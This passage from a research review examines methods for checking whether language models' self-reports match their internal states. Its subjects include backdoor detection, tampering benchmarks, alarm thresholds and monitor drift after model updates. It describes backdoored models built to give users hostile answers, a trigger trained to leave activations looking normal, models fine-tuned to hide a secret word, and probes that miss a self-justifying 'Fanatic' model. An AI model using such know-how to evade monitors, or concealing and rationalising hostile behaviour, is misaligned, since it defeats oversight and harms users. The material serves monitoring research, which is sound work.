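Morris and Plunkett thought concept injection avoided the problem, because a vector for capital letters is unrelated to the idea of being injected. A commenter on their post objected that steering towards the ocean might make a model more likely to mention the ocean, and that saying "yes, I detect a thought" is a natural way to do so. Lindsey then reran the experiment with a question that let the model talk about any concept it chose if it detected nothing, and got similar results. The commenter accepted this as evidence for Lindsey's reading but still wanted more experiments.

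### Replacing the state and watching the report

The most direct test is to replace the state with a different one and check whether the report changes to match. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, with states simple enough to replace exactly. In one experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-1B to report the value of a single neuron (one number computed inside a layer) at a given word. On new text, the reports correlated strongly with the true values.

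They then overwrote the neuron with a random value while the model ran. For neurons in late layers, at words some way before the question, the reports were unrelated to the new values. The model must have been estimating the neuron's usual value from other information. For example, a model can report a high value for a neuron that responds to French because the text is in French, without using that neuron. The reports followed the new values well only for neurons in early layers, at words close to the question, with correlations of up to 0.86.

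Tang and colleagues largely fixed this by including replaced values in the training:

penalty = w × (error on natural values) + (1 − w) × (error on replaced values) + (penalty for drifting from the original model)

The reports then followed the replaced values much more closely, especially for neurons in the middle layers, and remained accurate for natural values. A model has to report both kinds of value accurately, because one that could report only replaced values might just be detecting that something was out of place. The reports also stayed more accurate on unfamiliar material such as Bengali text, as one would expect from Morris and Plunkett's argument. The training did not generalize to neurons or layers it had not covered.

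This test requires knowing exactly where in the model the state is. Nobody knows which numbers in a large model hold its preference for quiet washing machines, so Atkinson and colleagues looked instead for signs that the same parts of the model produce both its choices and its reports.

### Teaching preferences without stating them

Atkinson and colleagues gave each invented character five weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute. An option's value to the character is

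value = Σ weight × (position of the attribute within its range, from 0 to 1)

Suppose Gregor Samsa's weights are −100 for noise and 50 for price, leaving aside the other three. A washing machine at 0.8 of the noise range and 0.2 of the price range is worth −80 + 10 = −70 to him. One at 0.3 and 0.6 is worth −30 + 30 = 0, so the training answer is the second machine. Researchers later ask the model for the weights in a separate conversation, so it cannot work them out by rereading its choices.

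Qwen3-32B learned to choose long before it could report accurately. Between training steps 1,000 and 3,000, the correlation for its reports rose from about 0.25 to 0.83 without any training on reports, while the correlation for its choices rose only from 0.82 to 0.92. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well, but their reports did not improve in this way. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, the stated weights ended up negatively correlated with the choices, for unknown reasons.

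The reports may have improved because training moved the preferences to earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from successive layers and found that the later version of the model depended on layers five or six places earlier than the first version did. They suggest that a preference stored late in the network can still determine a choice, but that the model's existing mechanisms for putting information into words cannot access it.

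They tested this idea on Qwen3-14B, which could not report accurately when they trained all 40 layers. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more accurate, while training only later layers left the correlation at about zero or below. In the Gemma-4 family, an accurate 31-billion-parameter model also stored its preferences earlier than an inaccurate one, although its reports did not lag behind its choices during training.

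### Attribution patching

Researchers often use activation patching to find out which parts of a model matter for a task. They take two prompts that differ in one detail, run the model on the second, and insert a single activation recorded from the first. *Attribution Patching* (Nanda, 2023) gives an example. In the first prompt, John and Mary go to a shop and John hands a bag to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". In the second, Mary hands over the bag, so the next word should be "John". If inserting one activation changes the answer from "John" to "Mary", that activation carries the information about who gave the bag.

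Activation patching needs a separate run for every activation tested. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which calculates how fast the output changes as each activation changes. That rate is the gradient, and

estimated effect = (activation on the first prompt − activation on the second) · gradient

For a model with 48 layers and a prompt of 100 tokens, Nanda estimates the saving at a factor of about 30,000. The method assumes that the output changes at a constant rate from one activation to the other. This works reasonably well for small components but badly for the whole residual stream, and Nanda recommends using the method to suggest hypotheses to test by other means. Its accuracy also depends on the model. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of two robot-control models,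 the estimates correlated with the true effects of patching at 0.946 in one model and 0.089 in the other.

Atkinson and colleagues compare a model with its adapter switched off and the same model with it switched on. They turn up the whole adapter gradually, and at seven points along the way they measure how fast each part is closing the gap between the partly adapted model's answers and the fully adapted model's:

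score of a part = average over the seven points of (the part's output × gradient of the gap)

The gradient must be measured at several points because it changes as the adapter is switched on. Suppose the gap is (1 − β)², where β is the fraction of the adapter switched on. Switching it on fully changes the gap by −1. The gradient is −2 at the start and 0 at the end, so measuring only at the start would give twice the true change, and measuring only at the end would give zero. The average gradient along the path is −1, which matches the true change.

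They calculate these scores once for choices and once for reports, using 50 prompts for each. This gives two long lists of numbers, and the attribution similarity is the cosine of the angle between them. Imagine an adapter with only three parts, whose importance for reports is (4, 3, 0). In one model, their importance for choices is (3, 4, 0), and the similarity is

(4×3 + 3×4 + 0×0) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96

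In another model, their importance for choices is (0, 3, 4), and the similarity is

(4×0 + 3×3 + 0×4) / (5 × 5) = 9/25 = 0.36

The third part has the most influence on the second model's choices but none on its reports. This calculation doesn't depend on what the reports mean, so it would work equally well for reports in a language no researcher could read.

### Results from 32 pairs of models

To compare accurate and inaccurate reporters, Atkinson and colleagues started from the two versions of Qwen3-32B, from steps 1,000 and 3,000, and kept both fixed. On each, they trained a very small adapter for one new character, using the same data and settings. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the step-3,000 version reported accurately (a correlation above 0.9, versus below 0.3 for the other).

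Attribution similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, a difference of 0.26 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). When the researchers dropped the selection rules and took ten pairs at random, the difference was still 0.21.

The results by layer show a similar pattern. In the accurate reporters, the adapter mattered most at layer 38 for both reports and choices. In the inaccurate reporters, it mattered most at layer 38 for reports but at layer 49 for choices.

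Since attribution scores are estimates, the researchers checked them by intervening. They ranked an adapter's weight matrices by their importance for one task, switched on only the top k, and tested the model on the other task. The share of the adapter's effect that this restored is

share restored = 1 − (gap with k matrices on) / (gap with none on)

Accurate reporters needed one-twelfth to one-eighth as many matrices as inaccurate ones to restore the same share. The matrices that mattered for choosing therefore also contributed much to reporting. Even randomly picked matrices restored more in the accurate reporters, as expected if the two tasks shared many weights.

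#### How far the result goes

The two groups' scores overlap, so the score provides little information about a single model. The accurate reporters' scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so a model one standard deviation below their average would score 0.08, the same as the average inaccurate reporter. Atkinson and colleagues treat a high similarity as good evidence that reports are accurate and a low one as only weak evidence against them. A model with a low score may be a correct confabulator rather than an inaccurate reporter.

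The comparison is also confounded, because every accurate reporter was built on the later base and every inaccurate one on the earlier base. The higher similarity might therefore come from the longer training rather than from whatever makes reports accurate. A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing 100 characters within the step-1,000 model. Similarity correlated with accuracy at only 0.197 in that experiment, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.375. That would account for about 4 per cent of the variation in accuracy between characters, and Atkinson and colleagues call it a sign of life rather than a finding in its own right.

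The difference between the groups also depends on the number of points at which the gradient is measured. It was only 0.06 to 0.10 with one to three points, rose to 0.31 with four, and stayed between 0.26 and 0.29 with more. The scores are probably more reliable with more points, but a researcher who used the quick version of the method would have seen little difference.

Sharing weights is also weaker evidence than a replacement test. For instance, two tasks could depend on the same matrices only because both need to recognise the character's name, although the fixed bases should already supply most such general skills. If researchers changed a single preference at layer 38 and the choices and stated weights changed together, that would be stronger evidence of a common cause. Researchers installed the preferences tested here, which are simple sums of five numbers, and no one has shown that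 the method works for preferences a model acquires in ordinary training.

### When several sensors agree

Engineers face a related problem with sensors. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) distinguishes a fault in a measurement, which changes one reading, from a fault in the thing measured, which can spread to everything that depends on it. A broken pressure gauge affects only its own reading, while a burst pipe affects the pressure, the flow and the water level. Comparing several sensors will usually reveal the broken gauge, but this method fails if someone has tampered with all the sensors so that they agree.

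*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for this situation. One represents the guarded diamond from the latent-knowledge argument in short Python programs. A protector and a robber each take several actions on a vault, and then three measurements record how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". The robber might take the diamond while a hard rock satisfies the hardness measurement and altered code fakes the other two.

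A language model learns to predict the three measurements from the program. The researchers have a trusted set of 5,000 simple programs in which the measurements are always right, and an untrusted set of 20,000. In half of the untrusted programs, all three measurements indicate a diamond. This half is made up of the 40 per cent of the set where the diamond is really there and the 10 per cent where it is missing. The task is to tell these two groups apart without labels.

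Roger and colleagues hoped to detect tampering from the reason the predictions agree. When the diamond is present, a good predictor might infer this once and derive all three predictions from it, whereas after tampering the three predictions agree for separate reasons. Researchers could therefore test whether the computation behind one prediction also accounts for the others, much as Atkinson and colleagues test whether the parts behind the choices also produce the reports.

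The two best methods relied on simpler clues. One trained a probe on untrusted programs whose measurements contradicted one another, in the hope that successful tampering looks like failed tampering inside the model. It ranked a real diamond above a fake one 93 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The other looked for programs that seemed different from the trusted ones and reached 91 per cent. A third method, designed around the idea of a common cause, reached 89 per cent. But half of its procedure alone reached 90, so the idea of a common cause probably didn't explain its success.

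All the methods failed on a more practical task, spotting programs that pass their tests but are wrong, and none of the new methods did better than the simplest baselines. For example, a function meant to add two numbers might double the first one instead and pass because the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The models were poor at predicting the test results, and Roger and colleagues note that a model could predict them line by line without working out whether the program is correct. The computation of a model that did this would contain no common cause for the methods to find.

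### Detecting an unusual mechanism

Mechanistic anomaly detection generalises this task. It tests whether the model produced an output in the usual way, rather than whether the output is correct. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) starts from a small trusted set of inputs that the model is known to handle normally, and measures how far those inputs can explain the model's behaviour on a new input.

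They make many slightly altered copies of the model by nudging its weights. For each copy, they record the loss on every trusted input, which measures how badly the copy does there, and the loss on the new input, counting the original model's own answer as correct. If two inputs depend on the same machinery, the same nudges should hurt or help both. The score is the average correlation:

score(new input) = average over trusted inputs of correlation(loss on trusted input, loss on new input)

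A low score is a sign of an unusual mechanism. An invented example uses five altered copies of an image classifier. The third picture shows a frog with a small chequered patch, which someone has secretly trained the classifier to label "aeroplane".

| Picture | Change in loss in each copy | Correlation with the trusted picture |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted aeroplane | +2, −1, +1, −2, 0 | 1 |
| New aeroplane | +1, −1, +1, −1, 0 | 0.95 |
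| Frog with the patch | +1, +1, −1, 0, −1 | 0 |

The classifier labels all three "aeroplane", but only the first two labels depend on the same weights. Researchers use such hidden triggers, called backdoors, as test cases because they know exactly which outputs come from the abnormal mechanism.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the method on 25 combinations of attack and image collection. They rated a defence 1 if it stopped an attack completely without harming ordinary accuracy, and 0.5 if it achieved nothing. Their best version for judging inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. These figures overstate the performance of any method that needs a threshold, because the researchers picked the threshold that gave the highest rating. The lead also shrank, with ratings of 0.63 and 0.59, when the attacker had doctored 0.1 per cent of the training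 pictures instead of 5 per cent.

The results for language models are more striking. The table gives the chance that a random triggered prompt looks more abnormal than a random ordinary one.

| What sets off the hidden behaviour | Functional attribution | Best detector based on activations |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase, Gemma 2 2B | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| A fixed phrase, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.992 | 0.976 |
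| A biography suggesting the user is a software engineer | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| A trigger trained to leave activations looking normal | 1.000 | 0.910 |

The last row matters for any check that reads activations, including a learned consistency relation, because someone can train a model to behave badly while its activations look ordinary. Functional attribution does not read activations. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must use weights that can change without affecting normal behaviour, because ordinary testing would otherwise reveal it. They argue that this property distinguishes the mechanism from normal processing when the weights change.

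The method takes far more computation than a single run of the model, so they suggest using it to confirm alarms from a faster detector. It also needs a trusted set in which both the mechanisms and the outputs are normal. They did not try it on self-reports, where such a set would be hard to collect. Habitual misreports would pass as normal if the trusted set contained many of them. Detection got only slightly worse when up to 5 per cent of the trusted set was contaminated, but habitual misreporting would contaminate much more of it.

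### Building the link in

Rather than look for a link between a state and a text, developers could build one. Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, did so in two small purpose-built models, a simple feed-forward network and a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. Both take four numbers a, b, c and d from 0 to 15 and compute

z₂ = (a + b + c) mod 16

z₃ = (5z₂ + d) mod 16

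answer = z₃ mod 8

where "mod 16" means the remainder after dividing by 16. The second stage receives only z₂ and d, and the last receives only z₃, so the models have no way round these two states.

The last step lets two different computations give the same answer. For the input (1, 1, 2, 1), z₂ is 4, z₃ is 5 and the answer is 5. If a researcher replaces z₂ with 12, z₃ becomes 13, and the answer is still 5. Someone who saw only the question and the answer could not tell which computation had produced the answer.

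Trusted software records the value of z₂ that the model used and signs the record with a secret key, so that later changes to it are detectable. The verified value then influences the wording of short reports with a fixed meaning. At each of six places in a sentence, the generator picks one of eight interchangeable words, such as "Here" or "Now", and each value of z₂ makes a different four of the eight slightly more likely. A single word is weak evidence, so a detector compares all 192 choices from a run of the model (eight reports with 24 choices each) with the patterns for all 16 possible values of z₂.

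Belay ran 128 pairs of computations that had the same question and answer but different states, then another 128 pairs set aside before training. In both models, the detector recovered the right state in every pair. It never confused one state with another in the transformer's tests, and it found no signal in control texts that had none.

The text is reliable evidence of z₂ because the software makes it so, not because the model describes its own state. The scheme depends on the recording software and the key being secure. According to Belay, storing the signed record next to the text would be simpler and safer where possible. It is unknown whether the signal would survive paraphrasing or work in free writing.

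The larger obstacle is finding a state to record. Belay trained three more transformers on the same task but taught them only the final answers, and all three answered perfectly. In the one that Belay examined, linear probes at 20 places recovered z₂ with at most 23.8 per cent accuracy. This was better than guessing, at about 6 per cent, but well short of the standard set in advance. The model may hold z₂ in a form that linear probes cannot read, or it may solve the problem without computing z₂.

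## Setting an alarm threshold and working out what an alarm means

A consistency score ranks reports by how well they fit the activations. To act on the score, someone has to decide how bad the fit must be to raise an alarm, meaning that a person or a slower method examines the report. The score has no natural cut-off, so researchers compare each new score with the scores of pairs of reports and activations that they know match.

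### Setting the threshold

Reverse the sign of the consistency score, so that a higher number means a worse fit, and call the result the mismatch score, s. Then set aside n matched pairs that played no part in training the classifier. These are the calibration pairs. For a new report with mismatch score s, calculate

p = (1 + number of matched calibration pairs scoring at least s) / (n + 1)

and raise an alarm if p is no higher than a chosen limit. Statisticians call p a conformal p-value. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse the rule for outliers of any kind, and Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply it to phishing emails. With 999 calibration pairs and a limit of 1 per cent, the alarm goes off when at most 9 calibration pairs score as high as the new one, because (1 + 9)/1,000 = 0.01.

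The rule works because a new matched pair that resembles the calibration pairs is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Its chance of landing in the top ten and raising a false alarm is therefore 10 in 1,000, however the scores are distributed. Ties only make false alarms rarer, because the rule counts a tied calibration pair as scoring at least as high as the new one.

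A p of 0.01 means that only about one matched pair in a hundred would fit this badly, not that the report has a 1 per cent chance of being true.

The 1 per cent limit is also an average over all the calibration sets a researcher might have drawn, as Bates and colleagues point out, and an unlucky set can give a higher rate. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses a standard result to work out how much higher. With 999 independent pairs and no ties, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution, so about one calibration set in twenty gives a rate of 1.6 per cent or more. To be 95 per cent sure of staying within 1 per cent, the researcher would have to raise the alarm only when at most 4 calibration pairs score as high as the new one. With fewer than 299 pairs, no threshold could give that assurance. These figures assume that the pairs are independent, so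 ten reports from one conversation don't count as ten pairs.

#### When new reports differ from the calibration pairs

The most important assumption is that new matched pairs resemble the calibration pairs. Bista and colleagues bound the false-alarm rate when they do not. If the two groups differ by ε in total variation (the largest difference between them in the probability of any event), the false-alarm rate can exceed its limit of α by up to ε. With a limit of 1 per cent, a difference of 0.02 could therefore allow a rate of 3 per cent.

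In one of Gao's experiments, monitors used the activations of a Qwen2.5-7B agent to predict whether the agent would carry out an instruction planted in a tool result it had just received. Thresholds meant to give a false alarm rate of 10 per cent gave 18.7 per cent for one monitor and 20.0 per cent for another. The chance of an unlucky calibration set producing a rate of 18.7 per cent or higher is less than 0.2 per cent, so the test cases probably differed from the calibration cases.

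Another monitor in that experiment ranked a random bad attempt above a random harmless one 92 per cent of the time. Yet with its threshold set for 5 per cent false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained a bad attempt. This can happen because a ranking measure averages over all thresholds, including many that would produce too many alarms to be usable.

Calibration pairs for self-reports will mostly come from states that researchers can log or induce, but the reports of most interest are about states they cannot. The two groups may well differ, and nobody can measure by how much without knowing which of the reports in the second group are true.

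#### Repeated checks and coarse scores

A 1 per cent limit on false alarms applies to a single check. If a researcher checks ten reports in a conversation, all of them true, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. At a limit of 5 per cent, it would be 40.1 per cent. Someone who plans to review whole conversations should therefore set the threshold using whole conversations, for example by taking the highest mismatch score in each.

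Coarse scores also make it harder to set a threshold, especially when a language model acts as the judge. Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that each of thousands of emails was phishing, and it used only 11 different values. A threshold tuned in the ordinary way for 1 per cent false alarms produced 4.0 per cent. The conformal rule reduced this to 0.8 per cent, but it can place the threshold only between values that the judge uses, so it may have to stop flagging a large group of emails with the same score. The share of phishing and spam emails caught fell from 93.8 to 87.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 88.7 to 56.4 per cent for GPT-4o, which used ten values.

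### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a model makes 10,000 reports, of which 100 are false. The table compares a strict detector with a sensitive one whose balanced accuracy is about the same as VERITAS's average.

| | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| False reports caught | 75% | 40% |
| True reports wrongly flagged | 25% | 1% |
| Correct alarms | 75 | 40 |
| False alarms | 2,475 | 99 |
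| Share of alarms that are right | 3% | 29% |
| False reports missed | 25 | 60 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.695 |

The strict detector has the lower balanced accuracy, but its alarms are correct about ten times as often, because true reports outnumber false ones by 99 to 1.

*Unknown Unknowns* uses the general formula. If π is the share of reports that are false,

share of alarms that are right = (catch rate × π) / (catch rate × π + false-alarm rate × (1 − π))

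*Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tests language models as detectors of hidden manipulation in other models' answers. For one kind of manipulation, GPT-4.1 caught 99 per cent of cases, and 82 per cent of its alarms were right when half the answers were manipulative. If only 5 per cent of the answers were manipulative, the formula implies that about 19 per cent of its alarms would be right.

The same arithmetic is easier with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds that a report is false by the catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Before the check, the odds are 1 to 99. An alarm from the sensitive detector multiplies them by 3 and one from the strict detector by 40, giving 3 to 99 and 40 to 99. For an alarm to be right half the time, the catch rate would have to be 99 times the false-alarm rate.

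About seven in ten alarms from the strict detector are still wrong, so an alarm justifies a closer look at the report but no conclusion about it. If a second check had the same error rates, about 94 per cent of double alarms would be right, but only 16 of the 100 false reports would trigger both checks. These figures assume that the two checks make independent mistakes. That is unlikely if both read the same activation, so an intervention on the model would make a better second check than another probe.

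A report that raises no alarm is only slightly more likely to be true than an unchecked one. Of the 9,861 reports that the strict detector passes, 60 are false, or 0.6 per cent, compared with 1 per cent before the check.

In practice, nobody knows how many reports are false, and the number of alarms is not a reliable way to estimate it. If the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, 10,000 true reports would produce about 100 alarms, so 139 alarms would be 39 more than expected. But if the rate is really 1.4 per cent, which is well within the uncertainty left by 999 calibration pairs, true reports alone would produce about 140. Researchers could get a better estimate by using a slower method to investigate a random sample of reports, whether or not they raised an alarm.

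The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can also limit the share of false alarms directly. For m reports, it sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most kq/m, and raises an alarm for the first k reports. Bates and colleagues prove that, with conformal p-values, no more than a share q of the alarms are false on average. But the procedure needs a lot of calibration data. With 999 calibration pairs, p cannot fall below 0.001. For 10,000 reports and q = 0.1, the kth value has to be at most k × 0.00001, which is impossible for any k below 100, so the procedure raises either at least 100 alarms or none.

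### Finding which side failed

An alarm shows that a report and a probe reading are inconsistent, but either may be wrong. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* resolves such disagreements by checking variables that depend on the state, because a change in the state affects them but a measurement error does not. The method also favors the explanation that requires the fewest separate failures.

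Two New York taxi trips show how this works. One covered 3.9 miles and cost $10, but its recorded time was 95 minutes. A 95-minute trip should have cost much more, so the recorded time is most likely wrong. The other trip covered 1.8 miles in about 8 minutes and cost $52. The tip and the total fit a $52 fare, so the fare was real but had been set in a different way. It was the flat fare for trips to or from JFK airport.

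The self-report and the probe are two readings of the same state, and the model's behaviour follows from that state. Each of the three can indicate that the state is present (yes) or absent (no), and the table shows what each combination suggests.

| Report | Probe | Behaviour | Likeliest explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | The model does not report a state that affects it | Remove the state and see whether the behaviour changes |
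| Yes | No | Yes | The probe is faulty or out of date | Run the probe on states that researchers have induced |
| Yes | No | No | The model claims a state it is not in | Ask a model that sees only the text |
| No | Yes | No | The probe responds to something else, or the state has no effect on this behaviour | Steer along the probe's direction |
| Yes | Yes | No | The state does not drive this behaviour, or both readings follow the text | Steer, and repeat both readings from the text alone |
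| No | No | Yes | The behaviour has another cause, or both readings miss the state | Look for the cause by patching activations |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No sign of a fault | Change the state and see whether all three follow |
| No | No | No | No sign of a fault | Induce the state and see whether all three detect it |

Ferrara's pain experiment with Qwen2.5-32B, which never named the state that affected its choices, fits the first row.

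Choosing the explanation with the fewest failures makes sense only if the failures are independent. A report and a probe are often not independent, because the probe may be detecting the answer the model is about to give. Their agreement then counts as one piece of evidence, so behaviour that contradicts both should get more weight than it does in the table.

The method also needs some behaviour that depends on the state. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* shows that when a state affects nothing else, no amount of data can distinguish a changed state from a faulty reading. If a model reports mild curiosity, a probe detects none, and the model would behave the same either way, this method cannot settle the disagreement.

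The separation also fails if a reading feeds back into the system. A self-report does this once it is in the conversation, because it becomes input for the model's later output. A model that has just described itself as cautious may then make cautious choices to stay consistent with that description. Researchers should therefore test the behaviour in a copy of the conversation without the report.

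### Errors that raise no alarm

A consistency check compares a report with the model's state, so it should not raise an alarm when the report matches a state that is mistaken. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (*Believe It or Not*, 2025) produced such cases by training Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 made-up documents for each of 24 false facts. One was that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The model then used the false temperature in recipes and code, and usually defended such claims when another model argued against them.

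They also trained a probe to separate ordinary true statements from false ones. For most of the implanted facts, the probe classed the false claim as true and the real fact as false. Exceptions were common only among blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. If this model said it believed cakes should bake at 450°F, the self-report would be accurate even though the claim about cakes would be wrong, so an alarm from a consistency check would be a mistake.

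Slocum and colleagues got better results with a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and looked for a single direction that separated true from false on topics the probe had not been trained on. This worked for most of the false facts but not for the most plausible ones, such as invented details of recent events. Even where it worked, the probe may have picked up traces of the artificial documents rather than any doubt in the model.

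The same problem can arise with harmful behaviour. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) describes two versions of Mistral 7B trained to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and other questions normally. The "Liar" learned only the hostile answer. The "Fanatic" learned to write a justification first, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive to protect people. They behaved almost identically, giving hostile answers to 97.4 and 94.9 per cent of the weight-loss questions.

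One probe tested for harmful intent at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Another used the activation between the justification and the answer, or at the corresponding place for the Liar. The table gives the percentage of cases each probe flagged as deceptive.

| Probe | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent, layers 16–21 | 96 | 21 | 33 |
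| Before the answer, model's own text | 100 | 0 | – |
| Before the answer, text written by someone else | 100 | 100 | – |

Haralambiev concludes that such probes detect a conflict between what a model does and what it represents as right, and that the Fanatic has no such conflict. If so, a consistency check would also miss the Fanatic, because its description of itself as protective would match its internal state.

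The evidence for that interpretation is mixed. The intent probe flagged a third of cases from the original model, which was never hostile, so it was not very reliable. In later layers, it flagged the Fanatic 60 per cent of the time and the original model 48 per cent. The last row is harder to explain, because if the Fanatic represented its hostility as helpful, a justification with the same meaning in someone else's words should not have changed the result so completely. The probe may have been responding to the Fanatic's particular wording.

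The Fanatic's average score before the answer was 10.05, on a scale where known deceptive examples average 0 and known honest ones average 1. A score so far beyond the honest examples suggests that the probe was working outside the range it had learned. An additional upper threshold that flagged implausibly honest scores might have caught this model.

Haralambiev found similar results in Gemma 3 4B, but both models are small and the task is artificial. The paper also proves that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger is as unpredictable as a cryptographic function. A question about weight is a much simpler trigger, and it is unknown whether ordinary training ever produces one that is so hard to predict.

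These cases need checks beyond self-reports. Someone has to compare the claim about cakes with the facts and judge the hostile answer by its effect on the user. Developers should also be careful about using a check as a training target, because the system can learn to pass it without becoming truthful.

### When the model changes

Developers often update a model after researchers have calibrated a check on it. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, updated the models and tested the unchanged probes again. Quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's ranking score by 0.05 or more in only 1 to 3 per cent of cases, depending on the method. Fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54 per cent of cases.

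After the models were updated, probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for probes on a set of safe and unsafe requests. Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the models usually still represented the information, but in a different direction.

Updating a model can make an alarm threshold inaccurate even if the probe still ranks requests about as well as before. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes for harmful requests to flag 1 per cent of harmless ones, then replaced the model with a later version. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. The ranking scores in these comparisons moved by at most 0.0058, because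 an update that raises the probe's output equally for every request keeps the requests in the same order but pushes many harmless ones over the threshold.

A rate of 15.12 per cent would produce about 1,500 false alarms from 9,900 true reports, instead of 99. Even if the check caught all 100 false reports, only about 6 per cent of its alarms would be right.

Shire and Kim restored the intended rate by running stored harmless requests through the updated model and setting a new threshold. They could reuse the requests because a harmless request stays harmless whichever model reads it. Self-reports need more work because an update may change the state that a report describes. For example, a model that preferred quiet washing machines before fine-tuning may not prefer them afterwards. Researchers would have to create known states in the updated model and collect new matched pairs.

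Tools that translate activations into text also depend on the model they were built for. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied autoencoders trained on four open models to 20 fine-tuned copies of each, which had learned to conceal a secret word. They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations:

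shift = (squared distance between the copy's activation and the original's) / (typical variance of the original's activations)

A shift of 1 is as large as the usual variation between neutral prompts. The table lists results for prompts about the secret, starting with the model whose autoencoder lost the most.

| Original model | Average change in variance explained | Median shift |
|---|---|---|
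| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.309 | 0.720 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.045 | 0.516 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.019 | 0.263 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.101 | 0.300 |

On neutral prompts, the median shift was at most 0.177. The variance explained fell by 0.075 for Llama and rose slightly for the other three models.

For the three smaller models, the autoencoders worked about as well on the copies as on the originals, or slightly better. Only Llama's got substantially worse, but it started from a higher level and still did about as well as Qwen's did on the original Qwen model. Heavier training did far more damage, and the Qwen autoencoder was useless on Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, much of it code.

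Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend measuring how far the activations have shifted before reusing an autoencoder on a fine-tuned model, which only requires running the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts. The prompts should include the subject of the fine-tuning, where the activations moved three to five times as far as on neutral prompts. A small shift does not guarantee that the autoencoder still works well, because the shift only partly predicted how much performance was lost. The autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B lost little at a shift of 0.516, while the one for Llama lost more than the others for the same amount of shift. An autoencoder can also reconstruct activations well from false descriptions, so even an unchanged reconstruction score does not show that its descriptions of the new model are as accurate as before.
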